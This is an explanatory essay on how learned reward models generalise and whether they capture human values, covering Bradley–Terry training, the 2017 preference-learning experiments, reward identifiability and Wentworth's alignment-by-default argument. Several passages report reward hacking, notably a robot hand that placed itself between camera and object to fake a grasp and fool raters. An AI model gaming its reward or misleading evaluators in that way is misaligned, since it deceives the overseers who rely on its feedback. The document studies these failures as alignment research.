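# How learned reward models generalise, and whether they acquire human value concepts

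## Reward models and the question of how they generalise

A reward model is a neural network that scores behaviour. Engineers train it on human judgements about which behaviour is better, then use its scores to train a second system. They do this with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to collect more of them.

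Research benchmarks usually supply the reward along with the task. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that many real applications have no reward, or none that anyone can easily write down, so designers have to build one. For a standard simulated walking task, they add up terms for staying upright, moving forward and not wasting effort. If they get the formula wrong, the walker may score well by doing something nobody wanted. Designers can avoid writing a formula by using a reward model. Few people could define a good backflip in equations, but most can tell which of two attempts is better, and a network can learn to predict their choices.

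People label only a small part of the behaviour that the network will later score, and its other scores depend on how it generalises from those labels. It may have learned something close to the human concept behind the judgements (a good flip, an honest answer), or a cruder feature that coincided with it in the labelled cases. Both would give the same scores on those cases, so the difference would show up only on behaviour that nobody had checked.

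### From comparisons to scores

Training starts from pairs of trajectories. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as a second or two of a robot moving; for a language model it is a prompt and its response. A person looks at two of them and picks the better one. The network scores each trajectory separately, and a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns the two scores into a prediction of the person's choice:

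$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores, and $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that the person prefers A. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding the same constant to every score therefore changes no prediction, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

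The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the choice the person actually made:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

In the example, the loss is about 0.31 if the person chose A and about 1.31 if the person chose B. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all labelled pairs, which raises the scores of chosen trajectories relative to rejected ones. This effect is strongest for pairs where the network was confidently wrong, and it weakens once the chosen trajectory scores well above the rejected one. The loss doesn't depend on the person's reason for choosing, so any two scoring rules that produce the same gaps on the labelled pairs have the same loss. The labels alone therefore don't fully determine the reward.

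To build a reward model for a language model, engineers usually start from a pretrained language model, the base model, and attach a small linear layer that converts its final internal state into one number. Unlike a network with random initial weights, the reward model starts with whatever the base model already represents about text.

### The 2017 experiments

Earlier researchers had learned rewards from human comparisons, but mostly in small problems or with hand-coded features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the method to deep networks. The group, from OpenAI and DeepMind, ran three processes at once. One network acted in a simulated world and trained on the reward predicted by a second network, the reward model. Software drew pairs of one- to two-second clips from the first network's behaviour and showed them to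 a person, who could choose one, declare a tie or decline to compare. The group continually refitted the reward model to the growing collection of answers.

The people judged whole clips, but the reward model assigned a reward to each moment, so a clip's score in the Bradley–Terry formula was the sum of its rewards. Training therefore had to divide the credit among moments that nobody had judged individually. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.73 above to about 0.71 and keeps every prediction below 0.95, however far apart the scores are.

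On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the system learned a good deal on most of them but never beat the first level of Qbert. Across these experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The group also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, using about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's post about the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a reward function written by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant backflip.

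The same post describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people comparing clips approved. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the raters could judge depth. The reward model may have learned exactly the judgments in the labels, but those judgments were wrong because the raters could see the scene from only one side.

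Today reward models supply the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adapts language models to people's preferences, and rank candidate answers when a model is in use (*C2*, 2026). Training now combines them with automatic checks on mathematics and code, and with written rubrics that a language model applies as judge, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026).

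### Reward model, value function and policy

The policy is the system that acts or writes the responses. The reward model scores what the policy does. A value function, also called a critic, estimates the total future reward from a given state.

Lecture slides from the engineering college Rose-Hulman (2020) use a grid world in which each ordinary square has a reward of −0.04 and the game ends with a reward of +1 or −1. If the best route from a square crosses three ordinary squares, including that one, before reaching the +1, the square's value is 1 − 3 × 0.04 = 0.88, ignoring chance events and any discount for delay. This value assumes a policy that takes the best route. Under a policy that walks into the −1 instead, the same square has a negative value, although its reward is still −0.04.

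The reward model and the value function also learn from different data. The reward model learns from human comparisons. The value function has no human labels and is trained to predict the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Errors in the reward model therefore pass into the value function, which can add its own. Some methods for language models don't use a value function. GRPO instead compares the rewards of several responses with each other, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes.

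The distinction between the reward model and the policy matters when an agent fails. Christiano and colleagues trained an agent in the driving game Enduro to stay level with other cars. It mostly did, but it had trouble when the background changed. The paper does not settle whether the reward model gave bad scores against the new scenery or the policy simply drove badly there. Better labels might fix the first problem but would do little for the second. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out a further mismatch in the method itself, since engineers fit the reward model to comparisons but then use it to train an agent. A model that predicts comparisons well can therefore still produce a poor policy.

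### Generalisation, distribution shift and inductive bias

Generalisation is how well a trained network does on cases outside its training sample. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases it was trained on and the cases it is used on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep-learning theory, lists distribution shift among the questions that classical generalisation theory cannot answer alone.

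This shift occurs routinely with reward models because the policy's behaviour drifts during training away from the behaviour that people labelled. Christiano and colleagues tested the effect of not updating the labels by gathering them all at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on without end. The labels in this test came from the game's own score, so human error cannot explain the result. The reward model had captured part of the true reward, and the policy maximised that part. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

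How a network behaves on inputs it has no labels for depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a learning procedure to prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) traces the idea to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who argued that fitting the examples is never enough to determine a single generalisation. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example with three data points, in which the inputs 4, 8 and 11 each map to themselves. The straight line $f_1(x) = x$ fits them, and so does the curve $f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, because the added product is zero at each point.

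| $x$ | 0 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1(x)$ | 0 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 15 |
| $f_2(x)$ | −352 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 323 |

(The paper uses arithmetic that wraps round at 19, so its second curve gives 9 at zero; the table uses ordinary arithmetic.) Almost everyone would bet on the line, but the three points give no reason to prefer it, so the preference has to come from somewhere else. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that past experience with other problems does not settle the matter either, because learning which bias to trust is itself a learning problem and needs a bias to get started.

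A designer can put the preference in by hand. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes a flexible polynomial with a penalty on the size of its coefficients, weighted more heavily for higher powers. Suppose the weight on each squared coefficient is 1 for the constant term and doubles with every power of $x$. The line then has a penalty of 2, while the curve, which multiplies out to $x^3 - 23x^2 + 165x - 352$, has a penalty of 180,478. The learner can still choose the curve if enough data support it, but the line already fits these three points. Neural networks have preferences of this kind even without an explicit penalty, including one for slowly varying functions.

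More data does not always make up for the wrong bias. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, gives the example of someone who logs their energy level for a few days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines in both directions. With enough entries, the graph becomes arbitrarily accurate between the first entry and the last. Outside that range, it rises or falls forever, while the person's real energy continues to go up and down. The site concludes that a system that learns what people care about should have a bias towards human values, because a powerful system is likely to meet situations unlike its training data. It does not claim that existing networks have this bias.

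### Three tests for a human value concept

A human value concept is a category such as fairness or harm, as people apply it to familiar and unfamiliar cases. Someone who understands fairness can apply it to a wage dispute, a card game, or an arrangement they have never seen. Three tests can provide evidence about whether a reward model has anything comparable.

1. Familiar cases: the model agrees with people on cases like those in its training data.
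2. Changed cases: the model still agrees with people when the setting, the wording or the policy's behaviour is different.
3. Structure: the model's internal representation relates values to each other as people do, so that if people think of cruelty as closer to harm than to unfairness, the network's internal states for the three stand in the same relation.

Engineers routinely run the familiar-case test by holding back some comparisons and checking the model's predictions on them. Christiano and colleagues held back about 37% of the comparisons from each reward network they trained, and adjusted the training to keep the loss on those pairs between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. But held-back comparisons come from the same raters and much the same behaviour as the rest, so a good result on them is only weak evidence that the model will predict well in changed cases. A model that handles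 one kind of change, such as new scenery, might also fail on another, such as the behaviour of a much stronger policy.

The structure test examines the network's internals, and its result can differ from those of the other two tests. In a typical language reward model, the score is a single linear read-out from a large internal state. That state could contain a detailed, humanlike representation of values even if the read-out depends mainly on something else, such as response length. Evidence that a network represents values is therefore not enough to show that its reward depends on them.

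The robot hand shows how a reward model can match human judgments on familiar cases but not on changed ones. Suppose the model gives a high score whenever the hand covers the object in the picture. (This rule is invented; OpenAI's post does not report what the network had learned.) With the original camera view, the model's scores match the raters' judgments on both real and fake grasps, because the fakes fool the raters. Once the researchers draw in the depth lines, the raters can see the gap between hand and object, and they reject the fake grasp. The model's score stays high because the hand still covers the object in the picture.

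## Why labels alone do not fix the reward

The robot hand's labels were wrong because the raters had a poor view, but even perfect labels would not fully determine a reward. Some changes to a reward don't affect any comparison, and the labelled cases may never separate what people care about from something that always occurs with it. Labels also record human judgement, so inferring a reward from them requires an assumption about how people judge.

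### Changes that no comparison can detect

The loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so adding the same constant to both leaves the loss unchanged. Adding a constant to the reward at every step also has no effect on the loss, as long as the clips have the same length. If clip A has rewards of 1, 0 and 2 and clip B has 0, 1 and 1, adding 5 to every step raises the totals from 3 and 2 to 18 and 17, and the gap is still 1.

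Adding a constant to the reward at every step matters if the agent can affect how long the task lasts. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which an agent loses 1 point for each step it takes to reach a goal. Adding 2 to every step turns the penalty into a bonus of 1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever. If every episode has the same length, the constant raises every total equally and does no harm, which may be one reason researchers so often fix the length. A language reward model that gives one score to a whole response also avoids this problem, because adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change which response is best.

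In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) treat the problem more generally. A reward is partially identifiable if several reward functions would fit the data even with unlimited labels. They work out which changes to the reward leave each kind of data the same, and whether those changes affect the resulting policy.

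In their most favourable case, people compare fragments of any length and make errors at exactly the rates that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Unlimited comparisons then determine the reward of every transition (a state, an action and the state that follows) that can occur in the environment. They also fix the constant that could otherwise be added to every reward, because people can compare a single transition with an empty fragment, whose total reward is zero.

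If people compare only complete trajectories from the start, a further kind of change goes undetected, called potential shaping. It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ as follows:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If $\Phi$ is height on a hill, the agent gains reward for climbing and, apart from the discounting, loses the same amount on the way down. Over a whole trajectory, the bonus for reaching each state cancels against the amount subtracted on the next step, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. If all starting states have the same $\Phi$, every trajectory's total shifts by the same amount, so comparisons between trajectories don't change. The best policy doesn't change either,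 so this ambiguity is harmless.

Skalse and colleagues find that most of the ambiguity is harmless in this way if engineers compute an optimal policy and use it in the environment where they collected the data. Error-free comparisons are one exception. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can choose a safe option worth 0, or a gamble that gives a prize half the time and a reward of −10 otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11, but −0.5 if the prize is 9, so the best choice changes. A person who never errs ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing with either prize, so their comparisons can't show which choice is best.

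Random errors help because people make more of them when the gap is small, so engineers can estimate the gap's size from the error rate. This could take a huge number of labels. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person would choose the safe outcome over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is 9. Engineers would also need people's real errors to follow the formula. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results depend heavily on this assumption.

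The other exception is a change of environment. Suppose pressing a button opens a door half the time. One reward function gives 2 if the door opens and −2 if it stays shut, and another reverses these values. Pressing the button is worth 0 on average under both, so an expert's behaviour would be the same. In a building where the button opens the door 90% of the time, pressing it is worth 1.6 under the first reward function and −1.6 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from such behaviour can take any average value for actions whose effects differ between the two environments.

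Comparisons of fragments avoid this problem, since people can compare the open door with the shut one directly. But the comparisons still do not determine the reward for transitions that could not occur during training. Skalse and colleagues note that if the new environment consists mostly of unfamiliar states, the reward there will depend mainly on the learner's inductive bias.

### Features that always occur together

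Imagine a platform game like CoinRun, which researchers have used for experiments of this kind. The player starts on the left, and in every training level a coin sits against the right-hand wall. People compare four trajectories, A to D in the table. They prefer A and B to C and D, and have no preference between A and B or between C and D.

| Trajectory | Reward for reaching the coin | Reward for reaching the wall | 3 × coin − 2 × wall |
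|---|---|---|---|
| A: runs straight to the coin at the wall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: reaches the same coin by a higher path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C: falls into a pit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: stays at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *New level, with the coin in the middle* | | | |
| E: takes the coin and stops | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| F: jumps over the coin and reaches the wall | 0 | 1 | −2 |

All three reward functions give a probability of 0.73 to each of the four preferences and 0.5 to each tie, so they have the same loss. Ten thousand more comparisons from the same levels would not distinguish between them. But in the new level, a policy trained on the wall reward would run past the coin.

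Unlike the added constant, this ambiguity would disappear with the right labels. A preference for E over F would count against the wall reward, but not against the mixture in the last column, which also ranks E higher. Comparing E with A would rule out the mixture, which gives E a score of 3 and A a score of 1, because someone who cares only about the coin would call it a tie. But to get these labels, designers have to think of moving the coin, and a real task has many features that they might not think of separating.

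When features do vary independently, very few labels can be enough to determine the reward. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of a child called Alice, who cares about exactly four things in a story: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. She rates four stories that contain these features in known amounts.

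| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear | Scary | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The four equations with four unknowns have one solution here, in which Alice gives rule-breaking a weight of −2, non-linear storytelling 2, scariness 1 and moral lessons −1. With the coin and the wall, the two features would have the same value in every training level, so the equations would have infinitely many solutions. Alice's case also assumes, generously, that somebody already knows every feature she cares about.

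### What people are judging when they compare clips

So far we have assumed that labellers compare clips by adding up the rewards in each. Christiano and colleagues made this assumption when they scored a clip by the sum of its rewards, which Knox and colleagues call its partial return. People may instead judge whether the agent is acting sensibly. Suppose that, in the task with a penalty of 1 per step, two clips both start five steps from the goal. The agent takes two steps towards the goal in one clip and two steps away from it in the other. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that a labeller is equally likely to prefer either one, but most people would surely prefer the clip in which the agent gets closer.

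Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far the agent's choices fell short of the best available ones. When actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $V^*(s)$ is the total future reward from state $s$ under the best policy. At the start of both clips, $V^*$ is −5. The agent that approaches the goal collects −2 and ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The agent that walks away ends seven steps from the goal, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Putting the difference in regret into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 98% chance that people prefer the first clip.

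For actions with uncertain outcomes, a fuller version of the formula removes the effect of luck. A person who judges by regret would disapprove of buying a lottery ticket at bad odds even if the ticket won.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret, covering every pair of clips of a given length, determine which policies are optimal. Regret is zero for clips made up of optimal actions and positive for all others, so the clips that people rank highest must be the optimal ones. Together, these clips show which actions are best in each state. The result holds even if people never make errors, and adding a constant to the reward now changes the comparisons if it changes the best actions. However, the theorem applies to a single environment, where the comparisons determine the best policies but not necessarily the original reward.

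To see which model describes people better, the group asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with smaller costs for road surfaces and roadblocks. The group taught the workers these rewards as sums of money, then dropped anyone who had clearly misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

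| Model of preference | Average loss on held-out preferences |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model predicts people's choices better, but neither model does so very well. The regret model's loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.57 for the choice the person made, compared with about 0.54 for the other model and 0.50 for a coin flip. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few labels, though both models succeeded with enough data. The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which becomes less plausible as tasks get harder to judge.

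The meaning of a reward model's output depends on the model of human preferences used to train it. If people judge by regret and engineers fit the partial-return model, the network's score for each step will tend towards the optimal advantage, which is how much worse an action is than the best one available. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of treating this score as a reward. One consequence follows from the definition of advantage, which depends on what the agent can do next. A network that has learned it therefore reflects facts about the training environment as well as the goal, and its scores could be wrong in an environment where different actions lead to that goal.

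### What evaluators believe they saw

Both models assume that people know what happened in the clip. The robot hand's raters did not, and they approved a grasp that never took place. Lang and Forré suggest treating feedback as a judgement of the behaviour the evaluator believed they were seeing. Their human belief model includes a list of features, the actual amount of each feature in a trajectory, and the amount the evaluator believes is there. The evaluator's values are a set of weights on the features. Ratings reflect these weights applied to the believed amounts, while the trajectory's true quality is the same weights applied to the actual amounts.

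In one of their examples, people who rate computer code sometimes miss a security vulnerability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evaluator values working code at 4 and a vulnerability at −10. Two working programs each contain a vulnerability, but the evaluator notices only one of the vulnerabilities and so rates the programs −6 and 4. If other ratings have already fixed the value of working code at 4, an ordinary least-squares fit to the real features gives both programs the average rating, −1, which implies that a vulnerability is worth only −5. A more flexible network could fit both ratings exactly by penalising only the vulnerabilities that evaluators notice.

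An engineer who knows what the evaluator believed can do better. The evaluator gave the 4 to code that seemed safe, so that rating contains no information about vulnerabilities, and the −6 gives the correct penalty of 10. The engineer can then apply that penalty to every vulnerability, including the one the evaluator missed. If the evaluator had never noticed any vulnerability, the ratings would not determine the penalty, and a reward that favours insecure code would fit them just as well.

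Lang and Forré prove a general version of this result. Ambiguity remains if some change to the weights would leave all the ratings the same but alter the true quality of some trajectory. It vanishes if the real features of every possible trajectory can be written as a weighted combination of the feature amounts that evaluators believed they saw. This can happen even when evaluators are wrong about many trajectories, as long as the engineer knows how they are wrong.

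Prior knowledge can also make up for missing observations. In another example, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid containing a button, and the evaluator watches from below, so they cannot see how high anything is. Their feedback is consistent with a reward that favours pressing the button in one arrangement of hand and button but penalises it in the mirror image. Assuming that the evaluator doesn't care about orientation rules out this reward.

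Nobody has a precise list of the features that real evaluators use. Lang and Forré show that an engineer could use a different belief model if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one can, and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They propose building one from large pretrained models, in the hope that human features are simple linear combinations of the models' internal features. They report no experiments on this proposal.

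### Telling values from errors

A learner needs some way to obtain a belief model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that looking for the simplest explanation of people's behaviour is not enough to work out their values and errors together.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$ that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and lapses. A pair $(p, R)$ explains the behaviour $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer cannot help.

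Suppose Maya always chooses tea over coffee. Each of these pairs explains her behaviour perfectly:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Maya chooses | A helper maximising her reward serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | tea | tea |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | tea | coffee |
| Hard-coded: takes tea whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | tea | either |

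Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding two minus signs, one to the planner and one to the reward, turns the rational pair into the anti-rational one, so their programs have nearly the same length. The same is true of a realistic planner with human biases, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

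The hard-coded pair is also a problem because its program is close to the shortest possible. Running a pair's planner on its reward produces the behaviour, so no pair can have a program much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The hard-coded pair needs only that program and a few extra instructions. A sensible account of a real person would probably be longer, because it has to specify which choices were mistakes and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. Someone would have to decide how much of each price reflected what the person wanted and how much was error. People in different cultures answer such questions differently, and individuals change their minds. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, but the tie between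 $R$ and $-R$ does not depend on it.

Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair can be written as a single character. The proofs exclude such cases by assuming a language in which operations like flipping a sign take little code. They also concern an idealised learner that prefers short programs. Neural networks have other biases, so the result doesn't predict what a reward model will learn.

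People constantly work out what others want, and they usually agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity, which they call normative assumptions. One might be that people mostly get what they want when a choice is easy, which would rule out the possibility that Maya is anti-rational. The Bradley–Terry formula includes a crude assumption of this kind, that people choose what they value except for random errors. This assumption determines the sign of the reward, but if everyone makes the same mistake, the formula treats the mistake as something they value.

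Knowing how a person reaches decisions can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet against Bob. She may want his money and think she has the better cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have guessed from his confident play that he will win. Her rewards in the two cases are exactly opposite, but she makes the same call. Someone who could read her decision procedure might see whether she was estimating the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided they knew what each part of the procedure stood for.

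Pretraining might supply some of these assumptions without anyone specifying them. A base model has trained on many descriptions of people regretting a choice or explaining someone else's mistake. For a reward model that starts from it, the ordinary account of Maya may be easier to represent than the anti-rational one. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, pretraining would have changed the language used to measure simplicity.

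This reply concedes their main point, because it breaks the tie with an assumption rather than with the labels or simplicity in general. If the assumption is wrong, the labels can't be used to detect the error, since the rival accounts fit them equally well. Reading more text doesn't remove the need for an assumption, because writing is also behaviour. An anti-rational Maya could write that she loves tea when she hates it, so taking her at her word already assumes that people tend to say what they mean.

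## The argument that training could find human values by default

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner needs some assumption beyond simplicity to tell people's values from their errors. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, describes how pretraining might supply one. Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, imagines that developers carry on with deep learning much as they do now, training a network first to predict data and then on human feedback. He asks whether the result could pursue human values without any special effort to make it do so. He thinks it could, but probably won't. The argument needs four premises:

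1. A network that predicts the world well contains a simple internal representation of human values.
2. The labels are good enough to favour this representation, but too noisy to reveal the labelling process, which includes the raters' errors, habits and limited view.
3. Supervised training therefore makes the reward depend on the representation.
4. The representation is accurate enough that a policy trained hard against it still does what people value.

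Wentworth argues for the first three and mostly assumes the fourth, since he describes success as the system having a basically correct model of human values. He gives the first premise a probability of about 70% and, if it holds, gives the rest of the path a 10–20% chance of working. These multiply to 7–14%, and his overall estimate is about 10%. He suggests perhaps half that for the long run, because the first aligned system would also have to help align its successors.

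### Natural abstractions and the pointer to values

Suppose a computer simulated Maya, the tea drinker, molecule by molecule. It could predict every cup she will choose. Her liking for tea would be somewhere in the simulation, but no variable would represent it. An engineer who wanted to reward a system for giving Maya what she likes would still have to specify which arrangements of molecules amount to liking something. Wentworth calls this pointing to values, and he thinks it is harder than learning a model that contains them.

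The same problem arises with trees, since a simulation of every molecule in a forest contains trees but has no variable for "tree". But neural networks trained for prediction often have something like such a variable, such as a single neuron that responds to trees or a direction in the combined activity of a few neurons. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of part of the world that many different learners would find useful for prediction.

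The exact positions of the molecules in an oak affect the air next to it, but a few metres away the random motion of the air has wiped out any trace of them. The oak's height and position still matter to someone across the field. The concept "tree" keeps only the information that survives at a distance. Wentworth calls a concept natural if it summarises everything relevant far away and depends little on the exact distance chosen. A complete physics simulation doesn't need such summaries, but real networks can't track everything, so he expects networks with different designs to arrive at similar ones.

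A comment under Wentworth's post gives a contrasting example, the concept "head or thumb but not any other body part". Anyone can understand it, but almost nobody would think of it when looking at a person. The commenter thinks naturalness is a matter of degree and depends on the learner's inductive biases as well as on the world. A learner that expects patterns to recur and to stay together in space will find trees more easily than one that doesn't.

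### Whether a good predictor has a simple representation of values

Wentworth compares human values to a tree's branching pattern rather than to the tree itself. The branching pattern is part of the information that the concept "tree" contains, and he argues that values may likewise be one component of the concept "human", if "human" is a natural abstraction. He doesn't think it's a problem that values evolved haphazardly, because trees did too.

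His later distinction between human values and their inputs, such as trees, cars and other people, weakens this premise. He is confident that the inputs are natural abstractions but much less sure about the values, which vary more between cultures than the idea of a tree does. Two societies may share the concepts of insult and free speech but disagree about whether to ban insults. A network could have simple representations of both concepts but no simple representation of how anyone weighs one against the other.

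In the original post, the 70% is the chance that human values have a simple representation, but Wentworth has since said that he meant the inputs to those values. On that reading, the calculation leaves out the chance that the values have a simple representation if their inputs do. If this chance were 50%, the overall estimate would fall to between 3.5% and 7%.

The argument can hold even if values are not themselves natural abstractions. Wentworth replied to one reviewer that values need to add only a little complexity to a system that has already learned many natural abstractions. The reviewer had made a similar point about the number of labels. A yes-or-no label can at best halve the number of candidate rules, so picking one rule out of $2^{1000}$ takes at least 1,000 labels. If the network's existing concepts cut the candidates to $2^{20}$, 20 well-chosen labels could be enough. Similarly,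 four story ratings fixed Alice's values once someone had named the four features.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued years earlier that some human categories are not natural. In *Unnatural Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008), an imagined opponent defends "poison" as a natural category because a simple experiment shows whether something is poisonous, even though substances harm the body in many complicated ways. According to MinibearRex's summary in *Seq Rerun Unnatural Categories*, posted for a later discussion, other categories are harder because people draw their boundaries around what matters to them. One example might be whether a drug that erases a painful memory harms the patient. No blood test could settle that question, and a predictor that does not value the patient's welfare might have no reason to draw the line where people do.

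Learning the category would help a predictor trained on human writing, since people argue about such cases and it has to predict what they will write. A reader in MinibearRex's discussion questioned the distinction between natural and unnatural categories, arguing that no category is natural if that means every rational being must use it, and that all are if it means every rational being could recognise it. Wentworth's argument relies on an intermediate condition, that a predictor can easily build the category from concepts it already uses.

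Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope go further in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* (quoted in Samin 2023, *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*), arguing that values cannot be very complex because almost everyone in a society understands them. Science can become very complicated because specialists divide the work, but every child has to learn values within a few years. They add that language models are already good at judging the morality of complex actions.

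The comparison with children is weaker than it looks. Samin replies that children already have brains disposed to want much the same things as their parents. *Human Values Are Contingent*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that our ancestors could predict other people by using their own brains as a template. Children may learn values quickly because they start with much of what they need. A language model starts without a human brain, though it trains on far more text than any child could read.

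Samin still expects a capable AI to learn what people value, and guesses that a full description of those values would take less than a gigabyte. A gigabyte is 8 billion bits, far more than anyone could supply one comparison at a time. The guess is compatible with Wentworth's argument only if pretraining supplies nearly all of the description.

This premise would gain support if a simple function of a network's internal state, such as a weighted sum, matched people's judgements of unfamiliar moral cases, especially if such a function could be found in several separately trained networks. The premise would look weaker if each kind of case needed its own weights, or if the function matched people's first reactions but not what they concluded after learning more. A failed search would be weaker evidence against it, because Wentworth warns that nobody knows what kind of object to look for.

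### Labels that are good enough but not too good

Labels are never a perfect record of what people value. Wentworth hopes they are noisy enough that human values fit them about as well as anything else does. A network that already represents values could then do well by using that representation, and training might never lead it to model the raters, even though that would do better. He admits that this may not work at any level of noise.

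Suppose a learner chooses the rule with the lowest total in bits, adding the length of the rule to a penalty for predicting labels badly. Suppose also that, after pretraining, the learner can express "people choose what they value" in 100 bits, while a full account of how the raters label takes 1,100. The raters' judgement agrees with human values on 99% of pairs, but on the other 1% something such as a confident tone fools them. Random slips then reverse some of the labels.

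| Labels reversed by random slips | The values rule beats guessing after | The labelling rule beats the values rule after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 200 labels | about 39,000 labels |
| 40% | about 3,600 labels | about 855,000 labels |

With a 10% slip rate, the values rule needs an average of 2.54 extra bits for each label where the raters are fooled. They are fooled on one pair in 100, so this adds an average of 0.0254 bits per label, which offsets the labelling rule's 1,000-bit disadvantage after about 39,000 labels. Between 200 and 39,000 labels, the learner uses human values.

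This range exists because the raters' mistakes are rare and the labelling process takes more bits to describe than human values do. Random noise does not create the range, since more noise moves both ends up by the same factor, about 20. If the labelling process took only 10 more bits to describe, the learner would switch to it after about 390 labels with 10% slips. If it took no more bits, nothing would lead the learner to use human values at all. Neural networks don't literally count bits, but they would need a similar preference for simpler descriptions for the premise to be true.

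The most damaging objection to this premise is that, for a strong predictor, the labelling process may be a more natural concept than human values. To predict human writing, the model has to represent what various groups of people say about values and what they approve of. Those concepts would fit the labels better than values would, and might be just as simple. Wentworth largely accepts this objection, which is the main reason he puts the chance of success at only 10–20% even if the network represents values simply.

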